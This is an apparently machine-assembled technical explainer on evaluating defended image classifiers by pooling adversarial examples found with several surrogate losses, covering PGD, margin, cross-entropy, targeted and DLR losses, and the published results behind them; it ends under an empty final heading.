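# Pooling adversarial examples found with several loss functions when testing a defended classifier

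## What does it mean to pool adversarial examples across losses?

Pooling adversarial examples across losses is a way to measure how well a classifier withstands inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. The evaluator runs several attacks, and in each one a search algorithm looks for a damaging alteration by maximising a different function, called the loss. An input counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly after every attack.

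An adversarial example is an altered input that causes a classifier to make a mistake. Most research concerns images, where changes too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists audio, translation and sentiment analysis among the other fields with the same problem.

### The classifier, the attacker and the quantity of interest

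An image classifier takes a picture $x$ and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of $K$ classes. It picks the class with the highest of the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. Many classifiers also convert the logits into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not affect the decision.

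Whether an altered picture counts as an adversarial example depends on the threat model, which is the statement of what the attacker may change, know and try. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value of every pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The permitted pictures form an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 around the original, written $B(x)$. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use this limit for the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard in *RobustBench* and assume the attacker knows the whole model. The limit is small enough that a frog should still look like a frog, so any change of label is the classifier's mistake.

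The 0-1 loss, $\ell_{01}$, records that mistake. It equals 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a test set of $N$ pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the evaluator would like to know

$$\text{true robust accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \ell_{01}(x', y_i).$$

The formula takes the worst case in the ball around each picture, then averages over the pictures. A single misclassified point anywhere in the ball makes a picture non-robust.

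The quantity is hard to compute because it depends on the worst case. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 whole-number settings within the limit, so the number of permitted alterations can have 3,780 digits. Random sampling does not help much, because it is likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it. No efficient general method is known, since the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Evaluators therefore search for alterations that cause errors instead of proving that none exist.

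### Why attacks climb a surrogate loss

An efficient search needs a way to tell whether it is getting closer to an adversarial example. For a neural network, the gradient normally provides this by giving how fast a function rises as each pixel value changes. The 0-1 loss has no useful gradient because it is 0 wherever the classifier is right and jumps to 1 at the boundary, so its slope is zero inside the correct region and undefined at the jump. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call direct maximisation of this loss computationally intractable.

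Attacks maximise a smoother stand-in, the surrogate loss. The two most common ones are both functions of the logits:

$$L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = -z_y + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}, \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y .$$

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, grows as the probability of the true class $y$ shrinks. The margin loss subtracts the true-class logit from the highest wrong-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

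Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 4.0 for "cat" and 3.1 for "dog", with much lower logits for the other classes. The margin loss is −0.9. A small alteration changes the two logits to 3.7 and 3.3. The margin loss rises to −0.4 but the 0-1 loss stays at 0, so only the surrogate reflects the progress toward a misclassification. A further alteration changes the logits to 3.4 and 3.6, which raises the margin loss to +0.2 and the 0-1 loss to 1.

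### One run of projected gradient descent

The standard method for climbing a surrogate loss is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the main test of robustness. (The attack ascends the loss; the name comes from the equivalent task of descending its negative.) One run goes as follows:

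1. Pick a random starting point inside the ball around the original picture.
2. Feed the current picture to the classifier, compute the surrogate loss, and compute its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Return any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
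5. Check the predicted label. If it is wrong, keep the picture and stop; otherwise go back to step 2 until the allotted number of steps runs out.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and projection $\Pi$,

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{B(x)}\!\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign} \nabla L\big(x^{(k)}, y\big)\right).$$

A pixel with a value of 100 in the original image might start at a random value of 103. With a step of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, and the projection then pulls it back to 108. Mądry and colleagues used steps of this size on CIFAR-10, with seven steps during training and 20 in their hardest test.

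An attack uses the surrogate loss to guide its search and the 0-1 loss to check whether it has succeeded. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) lists the two functions separately in its algorithm. The algorithm can also use a different surrogate each time it restarts from another random starting point, so a single attack can already pool adversarial examples across losses.

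A successful run proves that the image has an adversarial example, because anyone can check the one it found. A failed run is much less conclusive, because the ball may contain no adversarial example or the search may have gone in the wrong direction. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) named the gap between a model's true risk and the risk measured by one particular attack "obscurity".

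### Defended classifiers

Ordinary training offers almost no protection against adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits to 99.2% accuracy. Changing each picture by one gradient step, under a looser limit suited to that dataset, reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. A defended classifier is one designed to resist such changes. Some defences clean up the input before classification, and others try to detect suspicious inputs.

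The main defence is adversarial training, which builds the attack into the learning process. For each batch of training pictures, the algorithm first runs PGD against the network in its current state, then adjusts the network's weights to classify the altered pictures correctly. In effect it looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right],$$

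with PGD supplying an approximate answer to the inner maximum. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 45.8% after the 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures with ordinary training, so the protection had a price.

Adversarial training has since become the most widely studied family of defences, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit. The most robust model scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack.

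A high score under attack can also come from gradient masking, where the defence makes gradients useless to the attack but leaves the adversarial examples in place. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on it. An evaluator who sees one attack fail cannot tell from the score alone whether the classifier is robust or its gradients are masked, which is a good reason to run more than one attack.

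### The pool

Suppose the evaluator runs $m$ attacks, each with its own surrogate loss, and attack $j$ turns picture $x_i$ into $x_i^{(j)}$. Then

$$\text{pooled robust accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j = 1,\dots,m} \ell_{01}\big(x_i^{(j)}, y_i\big).$$

A picture survives only if all $m$ attacks fail on it, and the pooled robust accuracy is the share of pictures that survive. The formula is the same as the one for true robust accuracy, except that the maximum is over the $m$ candidates the attacks produced, not the whole ball. Since every candidate lies in the ball, the pooled accuracy is never lower than the true one on the same test set. The surrogate losses guide each search, but their values are not used in the count, so it does not matter that a cross-entropy of 2 and a margin of 2 mean different things.

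Pooled accuracy depends on which pictures each attack broke, so it can't be calculated from published accuracies alone. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy and 46.8% under PGD with a margin-type loss. If the two attacks broke as many of the same pictures as possible, the pooled accuracy is 45.8%. If they had as few broken pictures in common as possible, it is about 5%.

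Pooling runs a separate search for each loss and combines only the outcomes. Averaging the losses into one objective instead gives a single search that returns one candidate per picture. If one loss rises when a pixel brightens and another rises when it darkens, their slopes partly or wholly cancel in the average, and the search may find no adversarial example even though either loss alone would have led to one.

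Averaging the accuracies is a worse mistake, because adding weak attacks makes the defence look stronger. Xia and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, using an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.024 (about 6/255), and found 62.3% accuracy under one PGD attack with cross-entropy. They then expanded the test to 110 attacks within the same limit, combining 22 loss functions with five ways of producing the altered pictures, four of which transferred them from other models. The average accuracy across all these attacks rose to 77.6%, close to the network's 81.8% on unaltered pictures. Yet the most damaging single attack left 60.9% accuracy, and the network classified only 56.5% of pictures correctly under every attack. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, objected to a published benchmark partly because it scored each defence by an average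 over attacks, when the most effective attack is the one that matters.

All the attacks in a pool across losses must share one threat model. Xia and colleagues later added attacks under an $\ell_1$ limit, which caps the total change to a picture instead of the change to each value, and the surviving share fell to 3.5%. These added attacks gave the attacker more freedom, so the drop does not mean that the earlier losses had missed that many adversarial examples within the original limit.

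### How the practice took hold

The idea of choosing the strongest attack for each specific case is older than the field. Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *New CleverHans Feature* that it is common in computer security, though he did not know where it had started. Earlier that year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had advised evaluators to run many attacks and report the mean over the best attack for each image. Goodfellow named the technique "attack bundling", compared it with the usual ways of tabulating results, and added it to CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks. His definition is broad enough that even $n$ random restarts of one attack count as a bundle of $n$ attacks.

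Goodfellow, Athalye and Mądry also co-authored the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, which recommend reporting, for each example, whether any attack succeeded. The recommendation appears fairly far down the checklist, under special cases. Carlini and colleagues considered this strictly more useful than a separate figure for each attack, but noted that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the pooled result.

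Since 2020, evaluators have been able to use a ready-made pool. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and a picture counts as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, and the other two use different search methods, so the pool covers different algorithms as well as different losses. Later that year, Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard evaluation for their leaderboard. Bunzel took the robust accuracies in the 2026 comparison from that leaderboard, so the 75.28% for the leading CIFAR-10 model is also a pooled figure.

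## Why can an attack that maximises one loss miss an adversarial example that exists?

An attack can miss an existing adversarial example for two reasons. The surrogate loss may be highest at a picture the classifier still labels correctly, so even a perfect search returns that picture. Or the loss may be highest at an adversarial example, but the search may stop at a picture with a lower loss. Only changing the loss fixes the first problem. Changing the loss may also fix the second, as may more steps, a better step size or another starting point.

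### The three parts of the error

Xia and colleagues separate these causes by starting from the quantity an evaluator would ideally know and making it computable one compromise at a time. They work with risk, the expected share of inputs on which the attacker succeeds, which is one minus robust accuracy:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_1 &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell_{01}(x', y)\Big], &
R_2 &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell_{01}(x', y)\Big],\\
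R_3 &= \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{01}(x_L, y)\big],\quad x_L = \arg\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(x', y), &
R_4 &= \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{01}(x_M, y)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

$S(x)$ contains every picture that looks almost the same as $x$ to a person. Nobody can write that set down, so $R_2$ replaces it with the ball $B(x)$. $R_3$ checks only the point $x_L$ where the surrogate loss $L$ is highest, and $R_4$ checks the point $x_M$ that an actual search method returns. The total error is then a sum:

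$$R_1 - R_4 = \underbrace{(R_1 - R_2)}_{E_1:\ \text{perturbation set}} + \underbrace{(R_2 - R_3)}_{E_2:\ \text{surrogate}} + \underbrace{(R_3 - R_4)}_{E_3:\ \text{search method}}.$$

No choice of loss affects $E_1$, which comes from the threat model. True robust accuracy corresponds to $1 - R_2$, so pooling across losses can only reduce $E_2$ and $E_3$. Gradient masking is an extreme case of $E_3$. The surrogate error $E_2$ is never negative, because $R_2$ is the worst case in the ball. $E_3$ can be negative, because when the loss has its maximum at a point that is not adversarial, a search that stops before reaching it sometimes lands on an adversarial example by luck.

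Xia and colleagues saw signs that the loss can peak at inputs the network still classifies correctly. They ran PGD on cross-entropy against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and recorded how much the loss rose on each picture. Successful attacks mostly raised the loss more, but some failed attacks raised it as much as successful ones or more. In the ten failures with the largest rises, the probability lost by the true class was spread over several wrong classes, and none of them dominated. Xia and colleagues call these cases gradient traps. The cases show that cross-entropy can rise a lot without the label changing, but they don't prove that those ten pictures had adversarial examples.

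The accuracy figures from Xia and colleagues' 110-attack test are harder to interpret. Models trained with five versions of adversarial training classified 61.6% to 62.9% of pictures correctly under the attacks that used cross-entropy, and 55.8% to 57.8% under all 110. Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between surrogate and 0-1 loss. But each added loss also added a search, so $E_3$ shrank along with $E_2$. A control with 22 restarts of cross-entropy would have helped to separate the two effects.

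### What a cross-entropy value determines

Dividing through by $e^{z_y}$ puts cross-entropy in a form that depends only on how far each wrong class trails the true one:

$$L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j - z_y}\Big).$$

Write $m$ for the margin loss, the largest of the differences $z_j - z_y$. The sum has $K-1$ terms and the largest is $e^m$, so the sum lies between $e^m$ and $(K-1)e^m$, and

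$$\log(1 + e^{m}) \;\le\; L_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;\le\; \log\big(1 + (K-1)e^{m}\big).$$

Cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$ when the prediction is wrong, because $m$ is then at least 0, and at most $\log K$ when the prediction is correct, because $m$ is then at most 0. So a value below $\log 2$ guarantees a correct prediction, and a value above $\log K$ guarantees an error.

Between the two thresholds, the same cross-entropy can occur whether the classifier is right or wrong. A cross-entropy in that range corresponds to a true-class probability $p$ between $1/K$ and $1/2$. If all the remaining probability is on one wrong class, that class has probability $1-p$, which is more than $p$, so the classifier errs. If the remainder is spread evenly over the wrong classes, each has probability $(1-p)/(K-1)$, which is less than $p$, so the classifier is right.

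With ten classes the undecided range runs from 0.69 to 2.30, and with a thousand classes it extends to 6.91. With two classes the thresholds coincide, so the problem arises only with three or more classes.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the consequence with two outputs. In a ten-class case, output A gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Output B gives the true class 0.49, one wrong class 0.51 and the other eight 0.

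- Output A has a cross-entropy of $-\log 0.11 = 2.21$, and the prediction is correct.
- Output B has a cross-entropy of $-\log 0.49 = 0.71$, and the prediction is wrong.

If both outputs can be reached inside the ball, an attack that maximises cross-entropy moves towards A and misses the adversarial example at B. As the number of classes $K$ rises and the offset shrinks, the loss at A increases without limit while the loss at B approaches $\log 2$.

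The same loss works well for training because training minimises it. Cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so lowering its average towards zero forces the error rate down too. An attacker maximises cross-entropy, which can rise without the input being misclassified.

### A classifier with a misplaced peak

Outputs A and B are only two lists of numbers, and a sceptic could doubt that one classifier produces both within one ball. Robey and colleagues answer this with a complete example small enough to check by hand. The input has two coordinates, and three classes have the logits

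$$z_1 = -x_2, \qquad z_2 = -x_1, \qquad z_3 = x_1 .$$

The unaltered input is $(0, -1)$, its correct class is 1, and the attacker may move it up to 0.8 in any direction. Three points matter:

| Point | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input, (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | −1 | correct |
| Highest cross-entropy, (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | −0.2 | correct |
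| Highest margin loss, (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | +0.13 | wrong |

The point that maximises cross-entropy here is classified correctly, although an adversarial example exists within the same limit. At the maximum, both wrong classes trail the true class by only 0.2, and cross-entropy adds up their contributions. At the adversarial example, one wrong class leads and the other is far behind, so the sum is smaller. Both losses lie between 0.69 and 1.10, the range in which cross-entropy with three classes doesn't determine whether the input is misclassified.

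PGD might still find an adversarial example here. A run from the unaltered input climbs straight to the harmless peak, but a run that starts well to one side can cross a misclassified region on the way up. An attack that checks the label after every step would catch this. The two misclassified regions together fill just under 5% of the disc. A misplaced peak therefore makes a miss more likely but does not guarantee one.

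### The margin loss has its peak in the right place

The margin loss avoids this problem because its sign matches the classifier's decision. Croce and Hein noted that its global maximum is positive whenever an adversarial example exists. Xia and colleagues suspected that some surrogates might remove $E_2$ entirely, and recommended using many losses until someone proved it. Robey and colleagues give a proof in their Proposition 1.

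Define the best margin over all wrong classes and all permitted pictures:

$$m^\star = \max_{j \neq y}\ \max_{x' \in B(x)}\ \big[z_j(x') - z_y(x')\big].$$

The proposition states that an adversarial example exists exactly when $m^\star$ is positive. The proof has two short parts.

1. Suppose $m^\star > 0$. Then some permitted picture $x'$ and some wrong class $j$ satisfy $z_j(x') > z_y(x')$. The true class does not have the highest logit at $x'$, so the classifier gets $x'$ wrong.
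2. Suppose an adversarial example $x'$ exists. The class $j$ that the classifier picks there has a higher logit than the true class, so $z_j(x') - z_y(x') > 0$. Since $m^\star$ is the largest such difference, it is positive as well.

Robey and colleagues state the proposition with the convention that an exact tie, $m^\star = 0$, counts as correct, but their proof covers only nonzero values of $m^\star$.

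The maxima over pictures and over wrong classes can be taken in either order, so the evaluator can search one class at a time. For each wrong class $j$, the evaluator finds the picture in the ball that maximises the targeted loss $z_j - z_y$. With ten classes, that makes nine separate problems. If the evaluator solves each one fully and pools the nine resulting pictures, at least one of them is an adversarial example whenever the ball contains any.

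The three-class example has two targeted problems. The maximum for class 3 is at $(0.57, -0.43)$ and the maximum for class 2 is its mirror image at $(-0.57, -0.43)$. Both are adversarial examples.

The guarantee requires that the classifier decide by taking the highest of the same logits that the attack uses, and that the evaluator find the global maximum of every targeted problem. The first condition excludes defences that reject inputs or combine random votes. As for the second, Robey and colleagues write that an attacker can now maximise the classification error directly with gradient methods, but on a deep network those methods are guaranteed to find only a local maximum. Finding the global maxima is as hard as deciding whether the picture is robust, since their signs would settle that question. In Xia and colleagues' terms, the proposition reduces $E_2$ to zero and leaves $E_3$ unchanged.

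Only the sign of the worst-case margin loss determines whether a classifier is robust on a picture, so averaging the loss can mislead. Suppose classifier A has a worst-case margin of −0.01 on each of 100 pictures, so it is robust on all of them. Classifier B has +0.01 on 99 pictures and −100 on the last, so it is robust on only one. The average worst-case margin is −0.01 for A and about −0.99 for B, which makes B look much safer.

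Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that this can happen with almost any loss. The only losses that always rank classifiers by robust accuracy are positive multiples of the 0-1 loss, plus an offset that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy and the margin loss don't qualify because they vary among correct predictions. Le and colleagues also showed that, for a class of losses that includes both, a classifier with almost no robust accuracy can have a lower worst-case loss than one with perfect robust accuracy. This is a further reason to compare defences only by the number of errors.

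### A search that climbs the wrong slope

Gowal and colleagues isolate the failure of the search with an example in one dimension. A linear classifier has three classes, with class 0 correct, and the attacker may change the input by an amount $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The following numbers reproduce the shape of their example:

$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.5 + 0.4\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.5 - 0.6\,\delta .$$

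Class 1 comes closest to the true class at $\delta = 1$, where it is still 0.1 below. Class 2 rises above the true class near the other end and is 0.1 above it at $\delta = -1$. The margin loss is the higher of the two lines at each $\delta$, so its graph is a V with the bottom at $\delta = 0$. Its global maximum is at $\delta = -1$, where the example is adversarial, as Proposition 1 requires.

Gradient ascent follows only the local slope, so it reaches the adversarial example if it starts to the left of 0 but stops at $\delta = 1$, a correctly classified input, if it starts to the right. One random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$.

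The same two runs can be repeated with the two targeted losses. Maximising the loss for class 1 leads to the harmless end and finds no adversarial example. The loss for class 2 is a straight line that rises to the left everywhere, so every start leads to $\delta = -1$ and the pair of losses always succeeds.

An attack may need many restarts to find the adversarial example. In a more extreme version by Gowal and colleagues, the slope that leads to the example covers so little of the interval that two restarts on the margin loss succeed only 25% of the time. At that rate, 32 restarts still have about a 1% chance of missing it, while the two targeted losses need one run each.

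Gowal and colleagues measured how often this occurs by drawing a million one-dimensional linear classifiers at random. With three classes and two restarts, PGD on a single loss found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. It never failed when the attacker could reach both wrong classes, because either both ends of the interval are then adversarial or the loss rises steadily towards the adversarial end. When the attacker could reach only one wrong class, the success rate was 92.39%.

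When there were more classes, the single loss also became less reliable as the number of wrong classes within reach fell. A good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach, so the error from using a single loss tends to be larger for better defences.

### When targeted searches are guaranteed to succeed

Gowal and colleagues turned the example into an attack called MultiTargeted, which gives each restart a different wrong class as its target. They proved two theorems about it for $K$ classes:

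- If the classifier is linear everywhere and the permitted set is convex, MultiTargeted finds an optimal attack with $K-1$ restarts.
- The same holds if the classifier is linear only inside the permitted set.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball. For a linear classifier, each targeted loss is linear, and a linear function on a convex set has no local peak lower than its global one, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck. The margin loss and cross-entropy are instead convex functions of the input, which bend upwards like a V and can have separate peaks at different corners of the set.

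Robey and colleagues describe their proposition as similar in spirit to the theorems of Gowal and colleagues but valid for any classifier. However, the two results concern different errors. The proposition shows where the maximum lies for any network, but not whether a search will reach it. Gowal and colleagues prove that the search does reach it, but their proof requires linearity.

Deep networks are not linear, but some are nearly linear within a small ball. Gowal and colleagues checked this by computing the gradients of the logits at a hundred random points in the permitted set around each of ten test pictures. In a linear network, these gradients would all be the same. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were almost linear by this measure. A network by Mądry and colleagues for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was not, and each targeted loss on that network can have several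 local peaks. For such a network, Gowal and colleagues advise using the available computation for many restarts of one loss, because dividing it among nine targets leaves too few restarts for each.

They also built cases where the targeted losses have no consistent advantage even though the classifier is linear. The input has two coordinates and the permitted set is not convex. In one case, attacks from random starts reach the worst-case corner more often with the margin loss than with the targeted losses. Shifting the input slightly reverses the order. Each targeted loss climbs in one fixed direction and can run into a notch in the edge of the set, while the margin loss changes direction whenever a different wrong class has the highest score.

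This matters for deep networks because the set of logits that a ball of images can produce may have this shape. Gowal and colleagues responded with an attack for ten-class problems that cycles through the nine targeted losses and the margin loss.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

A search can also stall because the computer loses the gradient to rounding. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum over the wrong classes,

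$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla (z_j - z_y),$$

where $p_j$ is the softmax probability of class $j$. If the classifier is very confident in the true class, every weight is tiny. In exact arithmetic this would not hurt PGD, which uses only the sign of each entry. Computers usually store these values in single precision, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, and in that format a small enough number becomes exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel does not move.

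Suppose the true class's logit is 20 higher than that of its only rival. The rival's probability is then about 0.000000002, and the true class's probability is so close to 1 that single precision stores it as 1. The part of the gradient that would lower the true class's logit is therefore zero. The part that would raise the rival's logit stays nonzero until the gap reaches roughly 100.

A defence can get into this state by accident, since multiplying all logits by a positive constant doesn't change any prediction. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 before running the same PGD attack. On the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

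Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out which scaling of the logits gives the smallest relative rounding error in the gradient. They multiply the logits by a factor $c$ and look at the part of the gradient that moves the runner-up towards the true class. Its weight is $c(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is computed from the rescaled logits. They treat the maximum rounding error as fixed, so the relative error is smallest where the weight is largest. The weight is small when $c$ is very small, and also when $c$ is very large, because $1 - p_y$ then shrinks exponentially.

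With two classes, the best scale puts the true class's logit about 1.28 above the other. The weight at that scale is almost seven million times larger than at a scale where the gap is 20. With more classes, the best scale depends on all the logits, so the attack of Yu and colleagues recomputes it at every step.

The rescaling made a large difference on one CIFAR-10 network, which classifies 81.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 79.12% under PGD with cross-entropy and 40.12% after the rescaling. On the 14 other CIFAR-10 networks tested under the 8/255 limit, rescaling lowered the accuracy by between 0.64 and 3.19 percentage points.

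Rounding may not account for all of those smaller gains, because rescaling also moves the peak of the loss. A large factor concentrates the weights on the leading wrong class, which brings cross-entropy close to the margin loss, while a small factor spreads them evenly. In the three-class example of Robey and colleagues, which involves no rounding, doubling every logit leaves all predictions unchanged but moves the cross-entropy maximum from the harmless point to an adversarial example at about $(0.48, -0.36)$.

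The same mechanism probably explains a case where the logits were too small. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an attack that multiplies one defence's logits by 10 before the softmax, and attributes the attack's success to the stronger gradient. But such attacks usually use only the sign of the gradient, so its overall size makes no difference unless it rounds to zero. The more likely reason is that the multiplication changes how much each class contributes to the gradient.

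Targeted cross-entropy, which raises the probability of one chosen wrong class, loses its gradient at a different stage. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) showed that while the classifier is still confident in the true class, this gradient is close to the full difference between the target's and the true class's logit gradients. It fades only after the classifier has become confident in the target, and taking its sign does not restore it. By then the attack has already succeeded, so the fading does not matter to the evaluator. Targeted cross-entropy can therefore start changing an image on which the ordinary version is stuck from the first step.

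The gradient of the margin loss is not weighted by the predicted probabilities, so it does not shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. It still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask it as well.

### Why pooling helps when the margin loss is exact

By Proposition 1, a perfect search would need only the margin loss, or its $K-1$ targeted parts. But PGD stops at whichever local maximum its starting point leads to, and the same starting point in the ball can lead to a different maximum under a different loss.

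In the one-dimensional example, the margin loss is lowest at $\delta = 0$, but cross-entropy is lowest at $\delta = 0.41$ because it weighs both wrong classes and the line for class 2 is steeper. An attack that starts at $\delta = 0.2$ therefore reaches the adversarial example if it maximises cross-entropy, but moves to the harmless end if it maximises the margin loss. A single run succeeds from 70% of starting points with cross-entropy and from 50% with the margin loss.

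The advantage reverses with other slopes. If $z_1 - z_0 = -0.9 + 0.6\delta$ and $z_2 - z_0 = -0.3 - 0.4\delta$, class 2 is again the only one within reach, but the margin loss now succeeds from 80% of starting points and cross-entropy from 60%. The chances of success with two independent random starts are:

| Two runs | First set of slopes | Second set of slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss twice | 75% | 96% |
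| Cross-entropy twice | 91% | 84% |
| One run of each | 85% | 92% |
| One targeted loss per wrong class | 100% | 100% |

Mixing the margin loss and cross-entropy is never the best or worst choice in this table. An evaluator does not know in advance which slopes surround a given picture, and they vary across the thousands of pictures in a test set. The targeted losses' perfect score depends on linearity. On a real network, each of them also misses some adversarial examples, so they become further members of the pool.

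Yu and colleagues report measurements that fit this account. They ran the same 100-step PGD with each loss on 15 CIFAR-10 networks under the 8/255 limit. The margin loss reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy did on 12 of them and less on three. One of the three, a network trained with a faster form of adversarial training, kept 46.05% accuracy under cross-entropy and 47.02% under the margin loss. The margin loss was also the weaker attack on all five MNIST networks, by 0.09 to 0.24 percentage points. The margin loss has its peak in the right place, so it was weaker in these cases because the search failed to reach that peak.

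Pooling helps only where the losses fail on different pictures. All of these losses get their gradients through the same logits, so a defence that makes the logits jump erratically can make them all fail on the same pictures. Croce and Hein tested such a defence, a network whose output is a discontinuous function of the picture, and both of their PGD variants overestimated its robustness. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 8.0% on 500 pictures.

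## Which losses and logit proxies belong in the pool?

For a classifier that picks its highest logit, a sensible pool contains the margin loss or DLR, a rescaled version of it, plus targeted losses for the most likely wrong classes. Adding cross-entropy takes little extra work. Testing a defence with a different decision rule usually also requires a loss built for that rule.

### The common losses

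In the table, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ are the classes sorted from the highest logit to the lowest, and $t$ is a chosen wrong class. The attack maximises each loss.

| Loss | Formula | Purpose | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ | Lower the true class's probability | Peaks at a correct prediction, or its gradient rounds to zero |
| Margin | $\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$ | Close the gap to the leading wrong class | Stops at a wrong class that cannot overtake the true one |
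| Targeted | $z_t - z_y$ | Test one wrong class at a time | Class $t$ is out of reach while another is within reach |
| DLR | $-\dfrac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$ | Close the same gap, whatever the scale of the logits | Rises when only the third logit falls |
| Targeted DLR | $-\dfrac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$ | Test one wrong class, whatever the scale | Same as for the targeted loss |

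Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss for AutoAttack. While the prediction is correct, the true class has the highest logit, and the loss is minus the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. It lies between −1 and 0 in this case and turns positive once the classifier errs. The loss needs at least three classes, and Le and colleagues set it to 0 when the three highest logits tie, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

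The targeted version has a different denominator because $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$ would equal the numerator if the target were in third place. The loss would then be constant at −1, and its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this but requires at least four classes.

A loss's name may not match its formula. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports attacks with a "modified DLR" loss that has no denominator, which makes it the margin loss. The switch from cross-entropy was justified, because cross-entropy had failed to bring one network to 0% accuracy even when the attacker could set every pixel freely. Such an attacker can replace the whole image, so any remaining accuracy shows that the attack failed.

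A tester using targeted losses must choose how many classes to target. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each image, but ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, has 999. Gowal and colleagues therefore target only the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits. Two targets were enough to beat ordinary PGD with the same computation on three of their four CIFAR-10 networks and on all three ImageNet networks. The method fails on an image if the only wrong class the network could be made to predict is not among those $T$.

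Croce and Hein use the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unaltered picture as targets. Targeted DLR lowered accuracy more than ordinary DLR on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the largest gap was 12.5 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours targeted DLR, which had nine runs per picture while ordinary DLR had five. Even so, ordinary DLR did better on six of the nine MNIST models.

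### What happens when the logits grow tenfold

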